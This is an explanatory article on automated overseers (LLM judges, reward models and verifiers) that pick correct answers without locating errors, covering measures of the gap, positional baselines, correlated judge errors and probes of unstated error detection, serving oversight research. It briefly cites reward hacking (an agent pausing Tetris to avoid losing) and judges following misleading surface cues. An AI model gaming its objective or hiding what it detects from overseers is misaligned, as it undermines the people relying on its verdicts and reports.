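# Automated judges that pick the right answer for the wrong reasons: choosing correctly versus locating the error

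## What it means for an overseer to be right for the wrong reasons

An automated overseer judges another system's output so that people or programs can use the verdict to accept, rank or reward that output. Developers of large language models (LLMs) depend on overseers because human graders are slow and expensive. An overseer can choose the correct answer without having found what is wrong with the incorrect one. It may have responded to length or a confident tone, and a test that counts only correct choices will give it the same score as an overseer that found the error. Much of the research on this problem concerns what to conclude when an overseer chooses well but identifies errors badly.

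*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for advertisements for something called Tips, built on the idea of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. Response A offered four slogans with hashtags. Response B offered three, under a heading that described them as under 100 characters. Human experts preferred B. They commented that A never names the product, uses hashtags, which do not suit an advertisement, and exceeds 100 characters when the hashtags are counted. They also commented that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

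Wang and colleagues gave the same pair to two OpenAI models from early 2025, o3-mini and o3. Both chose B. o3-mini's reasons included that B presents its slogans as "Under 100 Characters" while A does not mention a limit, that B's emojis make it more appealing, and that B labels its options clearly. None of these matches any of the experts' four points. o3 missed the point about hashtags but gave the other three: A breaks the limit, A omits the name, and B drops the "in advance" wording.

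The character limit is the most telling item because both models mentioned it. A's first slogan is roughly 120 characters long with its hashtags and 95 without them, so checking the limit requires counting. The reason o3-mini gave relies on the heading, and would have favoured A if the same heading had appeared above A's slogans. However, o3-mini may have computed more to reach its verdict than it wrote down. Wang and colleagues call the pattern "deceptive alignment", a phrase that usually refers to a model hiding its real aims, but nothing in the example requires hiding.

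### Scores, verdicts and labels

Overseers differ in what they return, and this determines how much there is to inspect. A reward model returns a number. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard recipe. People or automated checks compare two answers to the same prompt and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected. Training then adjusts the model until the difference between its scores predicts the choice. If the two answers score s₁ and s₂, the model's probability that the first is the chosen one is

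1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The formula does not include the reason the chosen answer scored higher. On the Tips pair, a model that marks down hashtags and a model that counts characters could get the same credit.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade or compare answers. It returns text, usually a verdict with an explanation. Judges and reward models now overlap. *RRC* (2026) separates discriminative reward models, which map an answer to a single number, from generative ones, which write out their judgment. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts the LLM judge as the most common generative kind. A classifier returns a label from a fixed list, such as "vulnerable" or "safe" for code. A label or score alone includes no stated reason to mark right or wrong.

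One of the two main uses of these outputs is to pick answers. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a question and the overseer selects the one to keep. Malik and colleagues had a small open model write 16 answers to each of a range of test questions and let 113 reward models choose among them. A reward model's score on their benchmark, which mostly tests finding the one correct answer among four, correlated at 0.87 with how well its picks performed. Some models are also trained to select. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports that a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, trained to choose among candidates in mathematics and coding, consistently beat a majority vote.

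The other use is reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained writes answers, the overseer scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model toward answers that scored well. The benchmark predicted results less well here. Malik and colleagues ran such training with 17 reward models and found that those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good models, while some of the top scorers led to little improvement because they were built from a different base model than the one being trained. They conclude that accuracy is necessary for this use but not sufficient. The result shows that a count of correct choices can miss something that matters later, but it isn't evidence that the reward models relied on superficial features, since the cause they identify is the difference in base models.

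Training also creates a problem for the overseer that one-off selection does not, because the answers change in response to the scores. If emojis raise the score, later answers will contain more emojis, whether or not they are better, and the overseer will soon face answers unlike those it was tested on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known case in which an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris learned to pause the game so that it would never lose.

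### Choosing, judging and locating

Selection accuracy is how often the overseer picks the correct answer from two or more candidates. Random guessing gets 50% with two candidates and 25% with four. Verdict accuracy is how often the overseer, judging one solution at a time, rightly labels it as correct or flawed. An overseer that does this is called a verifier. Localization accuracy is how often the overseer identifies the actual error in a flawed solution, either by pointing to where it is or by describing what is wrong.

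A judge can locate an error correctly and still misdescribe it. In *RankJudge* (2026), a judge reads two conversations and must say which is worse, which turn contains the flaw and what type of flaw it is. On one pair, the weakest judge, gpt-oss-20b, chose the right conversation and the right turn but called an unnecessary refusal an evasion. It scored zero on the joint criterion, even though *RankJudge* acknowledges that its reading was defensible. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) is just as strict about answers that cite a document no longer in force. The judge gets credit only if it names the document and objects that another has replaced it. A judge that objects to the document's content instead gets no credit, because it hasn't identified the error.

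Researchers choose how strictly to grade a judge's explanations, and the scores depend on that choice, but even a looser criterion can reveal large differences between judges. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked only at cases where a judge had reached the correct verdict and asked whether its explanation identified the relevant error or point of comparison. On a set of hard items, Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations did so 83% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash's did so 44%.

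### Shortcuts, and a horse

A surface cue is a feature, such as length, formatting, tone or a source label, that may go along with correctness but does not make an answer correct. The heading over Response B is one. A shortcut is a learned rule that uses surface cues, works on the usual test data and fails when the cues stop tracking correctness. Geirhos and colleagues argued that problems researchers had already been discussing under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect were all symptoms of shortcut learning.

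In one toy example, researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with this arrangement, but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned where the shapes were and not what they looked like. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Tests on pictures with the same regularities can't tell these rules apart, and nothing in the training data marks shape as the intended rule. The same thing happens outside toy problems, as with a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from.

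An overseer trained on chosen and rejected answers is in the same position as the network. If the better answers in its training data also tend to be longer, training will reward it for picking the longer answer in many of the cases where it would reward picking the correct one.

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who seemed able to read, count and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. A commission found no trickery in 1904. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, reports the experiments that explained the performance. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, 98% of 42 answers were right if the questioner knew the number, but only 8% of 49 were right if nobody present had seen the card. With large blinders on, Hans answered 89% of questions correctly if he could see the questioner and 6% if he could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners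 made without meaning to when the taps reached the right number. Probably the closest the story comes to a test of localization is Pfungst's observation that, so far as he could tell, Hans never looked at the objects he was supposed to count, though the horse strained to keep the questioner in view.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude from cases like this that we should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its performance equally well. This rule assigns the burden of proof but does not establish which explanation is true, which is why Pfungst needed the cards and the blinders. Geirhos and colleagues also point to education research, where essay questions seem to discourage the rote learning that multiple-choice exams reward. Asking an overseer to name the error, not just pick an answer, changes the test in a similar way.

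### What a correct verdict lets one infer

The worry about overseers comes from research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks too difficult or costly for people to check directly. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) observe that studies in this field have mostly asked whether a judge correctly accepts or rejects a solution, and that far fewer have asked whether a judge that rejects a flawed solution has found the real flaw. Without knowing that, they argue, "we cannot be as confident that these approaches will generalize". A judge may have learned a rule of thumb that works on today's problems but fails on harder ones.

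They illustrate this with debate, a method in which two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge. If judges become less accurate as the questions get harder, they may be finding the debates more difficult to follow, or the debaters may have begun to make specious arguments because the truth gives them less of an advantage on hard questions. The second possibility is much more troubling for the method, but researchers cannot distinguish it from the first using verdicts alone. If researchers know where the errors are, they can check whether the debaters' objections identify real errors.

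This prediction is reasonable, but Recchia and colleagues do not test it. They show that some models judge solutions well but are worse at identifying errors, without trying those models on harder problems to see which ones' verdicts become unreliable.

Research on software security shows more directly how a correct verdict on one case can fail to carry over to another. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a program with a use-after-free bug, meaning that it uses memory after releasing it. An LLM correctly reported this type of bug but blamed the wrong line, relying on an outdated comment about what one function does. An engineer who followed the explanation could change that line and leave the bug in place. In a wider test, Hu and colleagues gave four LLMs 64 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a patched one. The LLMs called both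 versions vulnerable in 33% to 58% of pairs, depending on the model. In those pairs, the verdict on the unpatched function counts as correct, even though the LLM gave the same verdict when the flaw had been fixed.

The verdicts alone revealed this failure, though, because the test included the patched versions. The models' overall accuracy was between 46% and 60%, where a coin toss would get 50%. A test made up only of vulnerable functions would have made the models look far better. Verdicts on well-chosen test cases can therefore expose some shortcuts by themselves.

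A verifier's accuracy on a random sample also predicts its accuracy on further solutions from the same source, however it arrives at its labels. If it labels 900 of 1,000 randomly drawn solutions correctly, it will be right on about 90% of further solutions, give or take two percentage points. Similarly, Hans answered arithmetic questions reliably as long as the questioner knew the answer and stood where he could see them.

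The difficulty begins when the source changes, and the machine learning evidence on this seems at first to conflict. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on ordinary test data and on data that differed from it, including satellite and wildlife images. Accuracy on the first strongly predicted accuracy on the second, with exceptions such as some artificial image corruptions and a collection of tissue images. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) found that models with equal accuracy on held-out data could behave very differently under tests designed to resemble practical use, sometimes when the models differed only in the random seed that started their training.

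These findings are compatible. Miller and colleagues compared many kinds of models and found that the more accurate model usually stayed ahead. D'Amour and colleagues held accuracy fixed and found that a good deal could still vary. Neither group studied LLM judges or reward models, and neither let the data adapt to the model's scores as happens in reinforcement learning, so applying their results to overseers takes some extrapolation. Few would deny that, other things equal, a more accurate overseer is better. The results suggest that the disagreement is about two overseers with the same verdict accuracy, only one of which can name the errors. If the argument from Recchia and colleagues is right, that one should be more reliable as problems get harder. Alternatively, explaining an error may be largely a separate skill, and an overseer may detect flaws reliably while describing them poorly,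 much as a mathematician may be sure that a proof fails before finding the line where it does.

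## How to measure the gap between choosing and locating

An overseer that is far better than chance at both choosing and locating can have about the same gap between its two scores as one that only guesses. Suppose an overseer picks the correct answer in 85% of pairs and names the faulty step in 48% of the incorrect answers, a gap of 37 points. If each incorrect answer has ten steps, one of them faulty, an overseer that guesses at random would pick the correct answer 50% of the time and name the faulty step 10% of the time, a gap of 40 points.

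A fairer comparison is between the overseer's actual localization accuracy and the accuracy expected from its selection accuracy, after correcting for chance. The difference is the localization gap. If the overseer always either found the error or chose at random, its 85% selection accuracy would mean that it found the error in 70% of pairs and guessed right in half of the other 30%. With a one-in-ten chance of guessing the faulty step in that 30%, it would name the step correctly in 73% of pairs. It actually did so in 48%, so the localization gap is 25 points.

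### A guessing model

A little more algebra gives a rough idea of how well the overseer chooses when it has not found the error. The model below is an illustration and much simpler than any real overseer. Let A be selection accuracy, L localization accuracy, and g the rate at which an overseer that has not found the error names the right place anyway. In a share l of the cases, the overseer finds the error, names it and chooses correctly. In the remaining cases it names the right place at rate g and chooses correctly at rate c. Then

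L = l + (1 − l)g

A = l + (1 − l)c

and solving for the two unknowns gives

l = (L − g) / (1 − g)

c = (A − l) / (1 − l).

With A = 0.85, L = 0.48 and g = 0.10, the located share l is 0.38/0.90, or about 0.42, and c is about 0.74. So the overseer found the error in roughly 42% of pairs. In the other 58%, it chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so something other than locating the error was helping it. Surface cues may be the reason, but a corrected gap can also remain without any shortcut.

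If cues explain the 74%, the model predicts that making them useless would leave the overseer guessing at random on the 58%, and its selection accuracy would fall from 85% to about 71%. If the cues instead favoured the incorrect answer as often as they used to favour the correct one, accuracy would fall to about 57%. The first prediction is (1 + l)/2, which does not depend on A. An overseer with 95% selection accuracy and the same located share would therefore also fall to 71%, while one that started at 85% and reached the predicted 73% on localization would not fall. Experiments that alter the cues can measure these drops.

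The formulas assume, among other things, that an overseer that finds the error always chooses correctly. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) lists several claims that a judge's reasoning found to be refuted by the evidence, but for which the recorded verdict was "supported". If finding the error led to the correct choice only 95% of the time, c in the worked example would rise from 0.74 to about 0.78.

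In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) gave 15 open models medical notes to check one at a time. Each note with an error had a clean version that differed by one sentence, and a model had to flag the first and clear the second. Random guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs. Thirteen of the models averaged less than that, most of them because they flagged too many clean notes. Yet in the pairs where they flagged both notes, they had cited the sentence with the error 69% of the time on one English test set, compared with 13% for a random pick.

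The models may have detected the error and then also found fault with the clean note. Or they may have cited the sentence with the diagnosis because a diagnosis is an obvious thing to question. In 38% of these failed pairs, they cited the relevant sentence in both notes, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. If the second is right, a random sentence is too weak a baseline, and a better value for g would be how often a model cites the same sentence when it contains no error.

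The guessing model also assumes that an overseer either knows which step contains the error or knows nothing about where it is. But an overseer that has narrowed the error down to three of the ten steps will guess the right one a third of the time rather than a tenth. Setting g to one third lowers l to 0.22 and raises c to 0.81, even though this overseer knows more than one that guesses among all ten. The formula would then count a good deal of partial knowledge as choosing without locating the error.

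L may also miss errors that the overseer could have named. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 29 models check 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on correct solutions and on flawed ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.7 at deciding whether a whole solution was right and 52.5 at naming the first wrong step. However, the first score came from a prompt that had the model label every step, and the second from one that asked directly for the step number. When the first wrong step was instead taken from the step-by-step labels, Gemini's location score rose to 66.1, so about 14 of the 33 points between its two scores came from the prompt. The same change added 20 points for the smaller gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5 still scored 89.7 on the verdict and 76.7 on location when it labeled every step, so changing the prompt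 does not remove the difference.

L can also be wrong in the opposite direction, because an overseer may choose by a cue and find the error only when it has to justify the choice. L would then include errors that played no part in the choice, and the predicted 71% would be too high. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, give some reason to take this seriously. They found that when Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made mistakes, its written checks mainly justified a verdict it seemed to have reached already, for example by repeating a faulty calculation without redoing it. They could also make the model stricter or more lenient by changing its internal state just before it wrote about each step. Another weakness of the predictions is that l itself may fall when the cues change, because a misleading cue may stop an overseer from looking for the error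 at all.

### Counting case by case

Researchers who have kept the result for each case can avoid much of this by sorting the cases into a two-by-two table. These are the numbers the guessing model would produce for 1,000 pairs in the worked example:

| | Chose correctly | Chose wrongly | Accuracy within the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located the error | 465 | 15 | 97% |
| Did not locate the error | 385 | 135 | 74% |

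The accuracy in the bottom row directly measures how well the overseer chooses when it has not located the error. It requires no estimate of g, because lucky guesses about the location all go into the top row (58 of the 480 cases there). It also doesn't assume that a located error always leads to a correct choice, since the top row shows how often it does. The main drawback is that it needs a large sample. With 200 pairs, the bottom row would contain about 104 cases, and its 74% would have a margin of error of roughly eight points.

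Published totals alone give much less information than case-level results. If a paper reports only that an overseer chose correctly in 850 of 1,000 pairs and located the error in 480, then the overseer made at least 370 correct choices without locating the error. Accuracy in the bottom row, the 520 pairs where it did not locate the error, could be anywhere from 71% to 100%. These limits don't depend on a model of how the overseer guesses, and the wide range is a reason to publish case-level results.

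The table needs more care for a verifier, because a flawed solution has three possible outcomes. The verifier can accept it, flag it but name the wrong step, or flag it and name the right one. Many benchmarks count the first two as failures, but only the second is a correct verdict without a located error. Zhou and colleagues separate them, calling the first an under-critical mistake and the second inaccurate step identification.

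The right baseline for a verifier's accuracy in the bottom row is how often it flags correct solutions, not 50%, because a verifier that flags everything gets every verdict in that row right. If it flags 60% of the flawed solutions whose error it can't locate and 55% of the correct ones, it is barely telling them apart. The clean twins in the medical study are especially good for this comparison because they match the flawed notes in almost everything except the flaw.

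### What a guess by position can achieve

The 10% in the worked example assumes that the error is equally likely to be at any of ten steps. *MR-GSM8K* (2023), an early benchmark, scores a model's verdict, its choice of the first wrong step and its stated reason in turn. The verdict score penalizes models that call nearly everything correct or nearly everything wrong. The step score is plain accuracy, partly on the grounds that a model strongly biased toward some answers could hardly score well when there are many steps to choose from.

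That argument fails badly on some data. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied logs of AI agents that used software tools to serve simulated airline and retail customers. The task was to name the step at which a failed run went wrong. On the 110 failed runs in one retail split, a rule that always named the last step was right 96% of the time, compared with 12% for a method that used the agent's internal activations.

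The 96% resulted from the labeling convention. Most of these agents failed by giving up and handing the customer to a human, so no single action had put the goal out of reach. In such cases, the convention was to label the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Naagarajan and Streif then looked only at the 38 failures with a decisive step they could confirm by replaying the run. On those, the best positional rule was right 44% of the time and a random guess 43%.

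Positional lift, the proposed correction, is a method's accuracy minus that of the best rule that uses position alone. The three rules tried always name the first, the middle or the last step. To avoid overstating the best rule's accuracy, it is chosen on a random half of the runs and scored on the other half, and this is repeated over many splits. The lift is then reported with an interval and a test of whether the method beats the rule. In the retail split, the activation method had a lift of −85 points, meaning it scored 85 points below the best rule.

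Dividing the lift by the room left above the positional rule's accuracy gives the same formula as the located share l, with that accuracy as g. Naagarajan and Streif warn that this ratio becomes unstable when the rule is nearly always right. For the retail split the ratio is −23.3, which makes no sense as a share of errors located. Data like these cannot show whether an overseer locates errors, and no correction will fix that without new labels.

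The rate at which a random guess locates the error is easy to miscalculate. It is the average of one divided by each run's number of steps, not one divided by the average number of steps. In one airline split, the runs averaged 5.5 steps, and one divided by 5.5 is 18%. The correct rate was 50%, because 14 of the 34 runs had only one step, where a random guess can't miss.

Mathematics is a much better setting for the test. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level, with the first wrong step, if any, marked by experts. Naagarajan and Streif gave 200 flawed solutions from each of its four subsets to two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. On the grade-school problems, Qwen identified the first wrong step 52% of the time, compared with 19% for the best positional rule. On the hardest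 subset, Omni-MATH, it was right 33% of the time, compared with 23% for the rule. Both judges beat the rule on all four subsets, though Mistral's lead on the two hardest was not statistically significant. A simple text heuristic that looked for signs such as error words and repetition gained almost nothing on any subset. So the correction does not make every method look bad, and these judges were getting some information from the content of the solutions.

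The choice of positional rule still matters because errors in *ProcessBench* tend to come early. Always naming the second step is right about 28% of the time on the grade-school subset and 24% on Omni-MATH. Using 0.24 instead of 0.10 in the worked example lowers the located share from 0.42 to 0.32 and raises c to 0.78. The predicted accuracy is then 66% if the cues become useless and 47%, which is below chance, if they reverse. An overseer that has not found the error may guess less accurately than the best positional rule, so it makes sense to report l for both a random guess and the positional rule.

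### What counts as locating the error

In mathematics, judges are usually scored on whether they identify the first wrong step. Zheng and colleagues chose this rule because later steps are hard to grade. If a solution gives x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid even though its numbers are wrong.

Even with this rule, experts often disagree. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics, and added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on 80% of the correct ones but only 48% of the flawed ones, where they also had to agree on the step. The annotators had reference solutions to consult. Any overseer can therefore be expected to fall somewhat short at locating errors, and a benchmark that keeps only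 the solutions experts could agree on probably makes the task look easier than it is.

Another rule is to locate the first fatal error, the step after which the attempt can no longer succeed. The two rules often identify different steps. In *ProcessBench*, 52% of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct final answers contained errors, which were evidently not fatal. An overseer that skips a harmless error and names the later one that ruins the result would be wrong under the first rule and right under the second.

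Researchers can sometimes check for fatal errors mechanically. Naagarajan and Streif replayed their agents' runs and tested, after each step, whether the correct actions could still reach the goal. Only 66 of 596 failed runs had a step that made the goal unreachable. For a coding agent, the share was 8% when the test was whether the reference repair still made the program work, and 52% when the test was whether the repair could still be applied to the code. Many attempts also contain several errors (81% of the 143 agent logs in TRAIL had more than one), so some benchmarks, such as AdvancedMathBench, label the full chain of errors.

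An overseer can also lose credit because its instructions don't say which rule applies. Mistral-Small-24B named the labelled step in 41% of the failed runs in one airline split. This rose to 85% when Naagarajan and Streif explained that an agent that gives up should be marked at the point where it gives up. Most of the model's apparent inability to locate the failure came from misunderstanding which step to name.

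Researchers can ask the judge to describe the error instead of giving a step number, then compare its description with a known one. A blind guess is much less likely to succeed here, but a strict comparison can reject a correct description. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested judges on answers that contradicted a source document. When judges flagged an error, they cited the right passage 94.0% to 98.5% of the time. The text they quoted as the wrong claim contained the altered value only 71.0% to 83.6% of the time, mostly because they had paraphrased the claim. A lenient comparison may give credit to a judge that makes ten objections and hits the real error with only one of them. Limiting the number of objections, or counting the false ones, would help.

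*RealCritic* (2025) scores a critique by whether it leads to a correct new solution, with no matching step. This is close to what people want from a critique in practice, but it is a weaker measure of localization, because a capable model may ignore the critique and solve the problem from scratch, or may fail to repair an error that the critique identified correctly. To account for the first problem, the evaluation needs a baseline for how often the model reaches a correct solution without a critique.

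Asking a judge to identify the first wrong step seems the best default test for reliance on surface cues in mathematics, where the labels are good and an error's position explains little. Requiring the judge's description to match the actual error is stricter, and worth the extra effort where an overseer could point to the right place for the wrong reason, as the models reading medical notes may have done.

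### Why agreement among judges is not enough

All of these methods need solutions with known errors, which are expensive to produce. Running several judges and trusting the verdicts they agree on would be cheaper. This would work if the judges made mistakes independently, because several would then rarely make the same one.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared LLM judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities over a fixed list of answers and write no explanation. All of them graded texts such as essays and chatbot replies against the same written criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch then checked three LLM judges' verdicts on 84 of the most confident errors of one decision model, Jev. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts. If the errors were independent, the expected rate would be 50.3%, after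 accounting for how often each judge gives that answer on similar cases. For the second decision model, the observed rate was 86.5% and the expected rate was 47.9%.

On every set of texts with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human ratings. Pooling their verdicts never reliably beat the best single judge. Some of the judges' departures from the human ratings are debatable as errors, because the human raters disagreed with one another on most of the cases that several of them rated. Unstated conventions among the raters might explain others. The study shows that agreement among the judges is poor evidence that they are right, but because of these doubts it doesn't show that they share a shortcut.

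Other panels show the same thing. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula puts their worth at

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) put ten judges at about 3.5, and found that using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not get rid of the shared errors.

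If several judges have learned to favour the longer answer, they will agree whenever one answer is much longer, even if that answer is wrong. Asking them to also name the error helps only if someone knows where the error is. Judges can also agree on a location because of a shared bias. The medical models, for example, often cited the same sentence whether or not it contained a mistake.

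## Why a gap need not mean a shortcut

Getting from a localization gap to the conclusion that an overseer relies on surface cues takes four premises:

1. The overseer chooses correctly more often than the errors it locates would explain.
2. The labels mark the right places, so a miss really is a miss.
3. An overseer that has detected an error will name it when asked.
4. An overseer that has not detected the error can beat chance only by using surface cues.

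The measurements so far bear only on the first premise, and each of the others is false in some cases. The labels may be disputable. An overseer may detect an error but be unable to describe it or trace it to one step. Or it may have solved the problem itself and compared final answers, which is a good way to choose. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and the overseer may also be using surface cues, so it matters which observations would distinguish these possibilities.

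### Detecting an error without naming it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) measured something close to a localization gap. They trained language models to answer questions, predict whether an answer has a flaw, and write a critique pointing one out. They trained a single model on all these tasks so that anything it could use to judge an answer would also be available when it wrote a critique.

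They then compared two ways of picking the better of two answers. One used the model's own prediction of whether each answer was flawed. The other used its written critiques, after people (or, on artificial tasks, a program) had checked whether each critique was valid. Using the predictions led to better answers when the task was to summarize part of a text, and also on 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle in which a critique must name a condition that the proposed solution violates. The critiques worked better for six-digit addition and RACE, a reading comprehension test. On the summaries, the difference stayed about the same as the models got larger.

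Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not articulate. But they also described how a surface cue could produce the gap on summaries. A model might recognize a particular human labeler's writing style and guess that the answer is flawed because that person's answers often are. The logic puzzles rule out this cue, so they are better evidence that models detect errors they don't express, although the wrong solutions may have had other patterns that a model could use.

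Later researchers have looked inside the models for signs that they detect errors without saying so. They train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input and predicts, for example, whether the model's reasoning is wrong. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random wrong case above a random right one, so 0.5 is chance. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.95 for such a probe. The models' stated confidence hardly differed, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong reasoning and 4.87 for right reasoning. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) reports an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models tested, for probes detecting errors planted in chains of arithmetic.

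In these experiments, models worked on problems themselves rather than overseeing someone else's solution. A successful probe also shows only that the information can be extracted, not that the model uses it. Goel and colleagues' probes were close to chance at predicting whether a planted error would spoil the final answer. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the signal to fix errors, and all four failed.

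Probes can pick up cues too. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) includes a task where the right label depends on whether an identifier exists in a fixed knowledge base. For one model, knowing only which identifier it was gave an AUROC of 0.98. Adding hidden states to the information from the model's outputs improved the AUROC by at most 0.004 on this task, and by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions.

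In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 judges on pairs of answers in which the worse one looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, while probes on the same judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time. The probes could have learned little more than to pick the shorter answer, which would have scored 79.9%. But with the influence of length, position and other measured surface features removed, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when the labels were shuffled.

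This complicates the idea that unexpressed detection is an alternative to a shortcut. The judges' activations contained useful information about which answer was better, but their verdicts were less accurate than chance on pairs designed to mislead them. A judge can apparently have the information and still follow a misleading cue. Mukherjee and Sitaram also showed that editing the activations changes the verdict, but they don't claim that the judges used the information their probes extracted. The probes predicted which answer people preferred, not where the error was.

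Changing a verifier's activations can make it name errors it had missed. In the study of verifier strictness discussed earlier, Zhou and colleagues computed the average difference between a verifier's hidden states just before it rightly rejected a step and just before it wrongly accepted one. At the best setting, adding this difference to Qwen3-8B's hidden states while it checked solutions reduced the number of flawed solutions it accepted by a third. In one case, the unmodified model had accepted a simplification to x + 44. The modified model's output stated that −16 + 100 is 84, not 69, and gave the correct result, x + 59. The model was therefore able to name this error, but it may have found it only when the intervention led it to redo the arithmetic. Its original verdict was also wrong, so this isn't quite a case of a verifier reaching the correct verdict without locating the error.

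*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel. The researchers inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 models on grade-school problems. In 55% to 78% of runs, the models left the mistake uncorrected in their reasoning and still gave the right final answer. They corrected it explicitly in fewer than 6%. The models still recovered silently when the researchers hid the question, which makes it less likely that they were simply solving the problem again. However, they recovered this way much less often from their own mistakes. The smallest R1 model did so in about one in nine of the runs where its reasoning had gone wrong. Planted errors may be unusually easy to detect, which is a reason for caution about most of the evidence in this area.

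If an overseer detects an error but doesn't name it, repairing only that error should remove both the internal signal and the negative verdict. If the overseer relies on a cue instead, both should remain. If overseers do detect errors they don't name, asking them in a different way should also recover many of the missing locations, as happened when Pandit and colleagues had models label every step.

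### Solving the problem instead of checking it

A verifier can ignore the steps of a solution, work out its own answer and reject the solution if the final answers differ. In the worked example from the previous section, an overseer that solved 70% of the problems and guessed on the rest would choose correctly in 85% of pairs without reading any of the steps.

Agreement with an answer the overseer derived independently is real evidence of correctness, not a surface cue. But that evidence is only as reliable as the overseer's ability to solve the problem, which seriously limits its use in scalable oversight.

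Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found signs of this strategy when they used 15 models as both solvers and verifiers. As problems got harder, verifiers accepted fewer of the correct solutions, but their success at rejecting wrong ones showed no consistent trend. We would expect this pattern if the verifiers were comparing solutions with their own answers, which were wrong more often on harder problems.

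In one example, Alice and Bob start with matching bags of balls. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The correct answer is 1/3, because returning either of two of the six balls in Bob's bag would make the bags match again. GPT-4o, checking a solution that reached 1/3, agreed that two of the six outcomes were favourable, but rejected the solution because its own answer was 1/5.

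The strategy can push a verifier below chance. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It will reject every correct answer and accept a wrong answer whenever the solver picked the same option, which happens half the time if the choices are random. Its average accuracy on correct and wrong answers is then 25%. Zhou and colleagues observed below-chance accuracy on hard questions in the language-reasoning set, which includes three-way questions, but not in mathematics or on questions with ten options. Reliance on length or tone would not obviously produce that pattern.

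The text of a critique can also show that the critic is comparing final answers. To create training data, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, had a model critique solutions while it could see a correct reference solution. The model often approved every intermediate step and then declared the last one wrong when the final answer didn't match the reference. To filter out such critiques, they kept only those whose proposed correction passed a further check. A model trained without the filter scored 3.0 points lower on identifying errors but only 0.8 lower on producing a correct solution. Answer-matching would be expected to cause a larger loss on identifying errors, although the filter also removes other bad critiques.

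An overseer that knows the correct answer can still fail to locate the error. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models flawed student solutions and asked for the first wrong step. With the reference solution, the best model, Google's LearnLM-1.5-Pro, found the step in 64% of grade-school solutions and 50% of more advanced ones, up from 55% and 43% without it. An overseer with the reference could correctly reject every flawed solution by comparing its final answer with the reference, without relying on any surface cue, and still miss the first wrong step in a third to a half of them.

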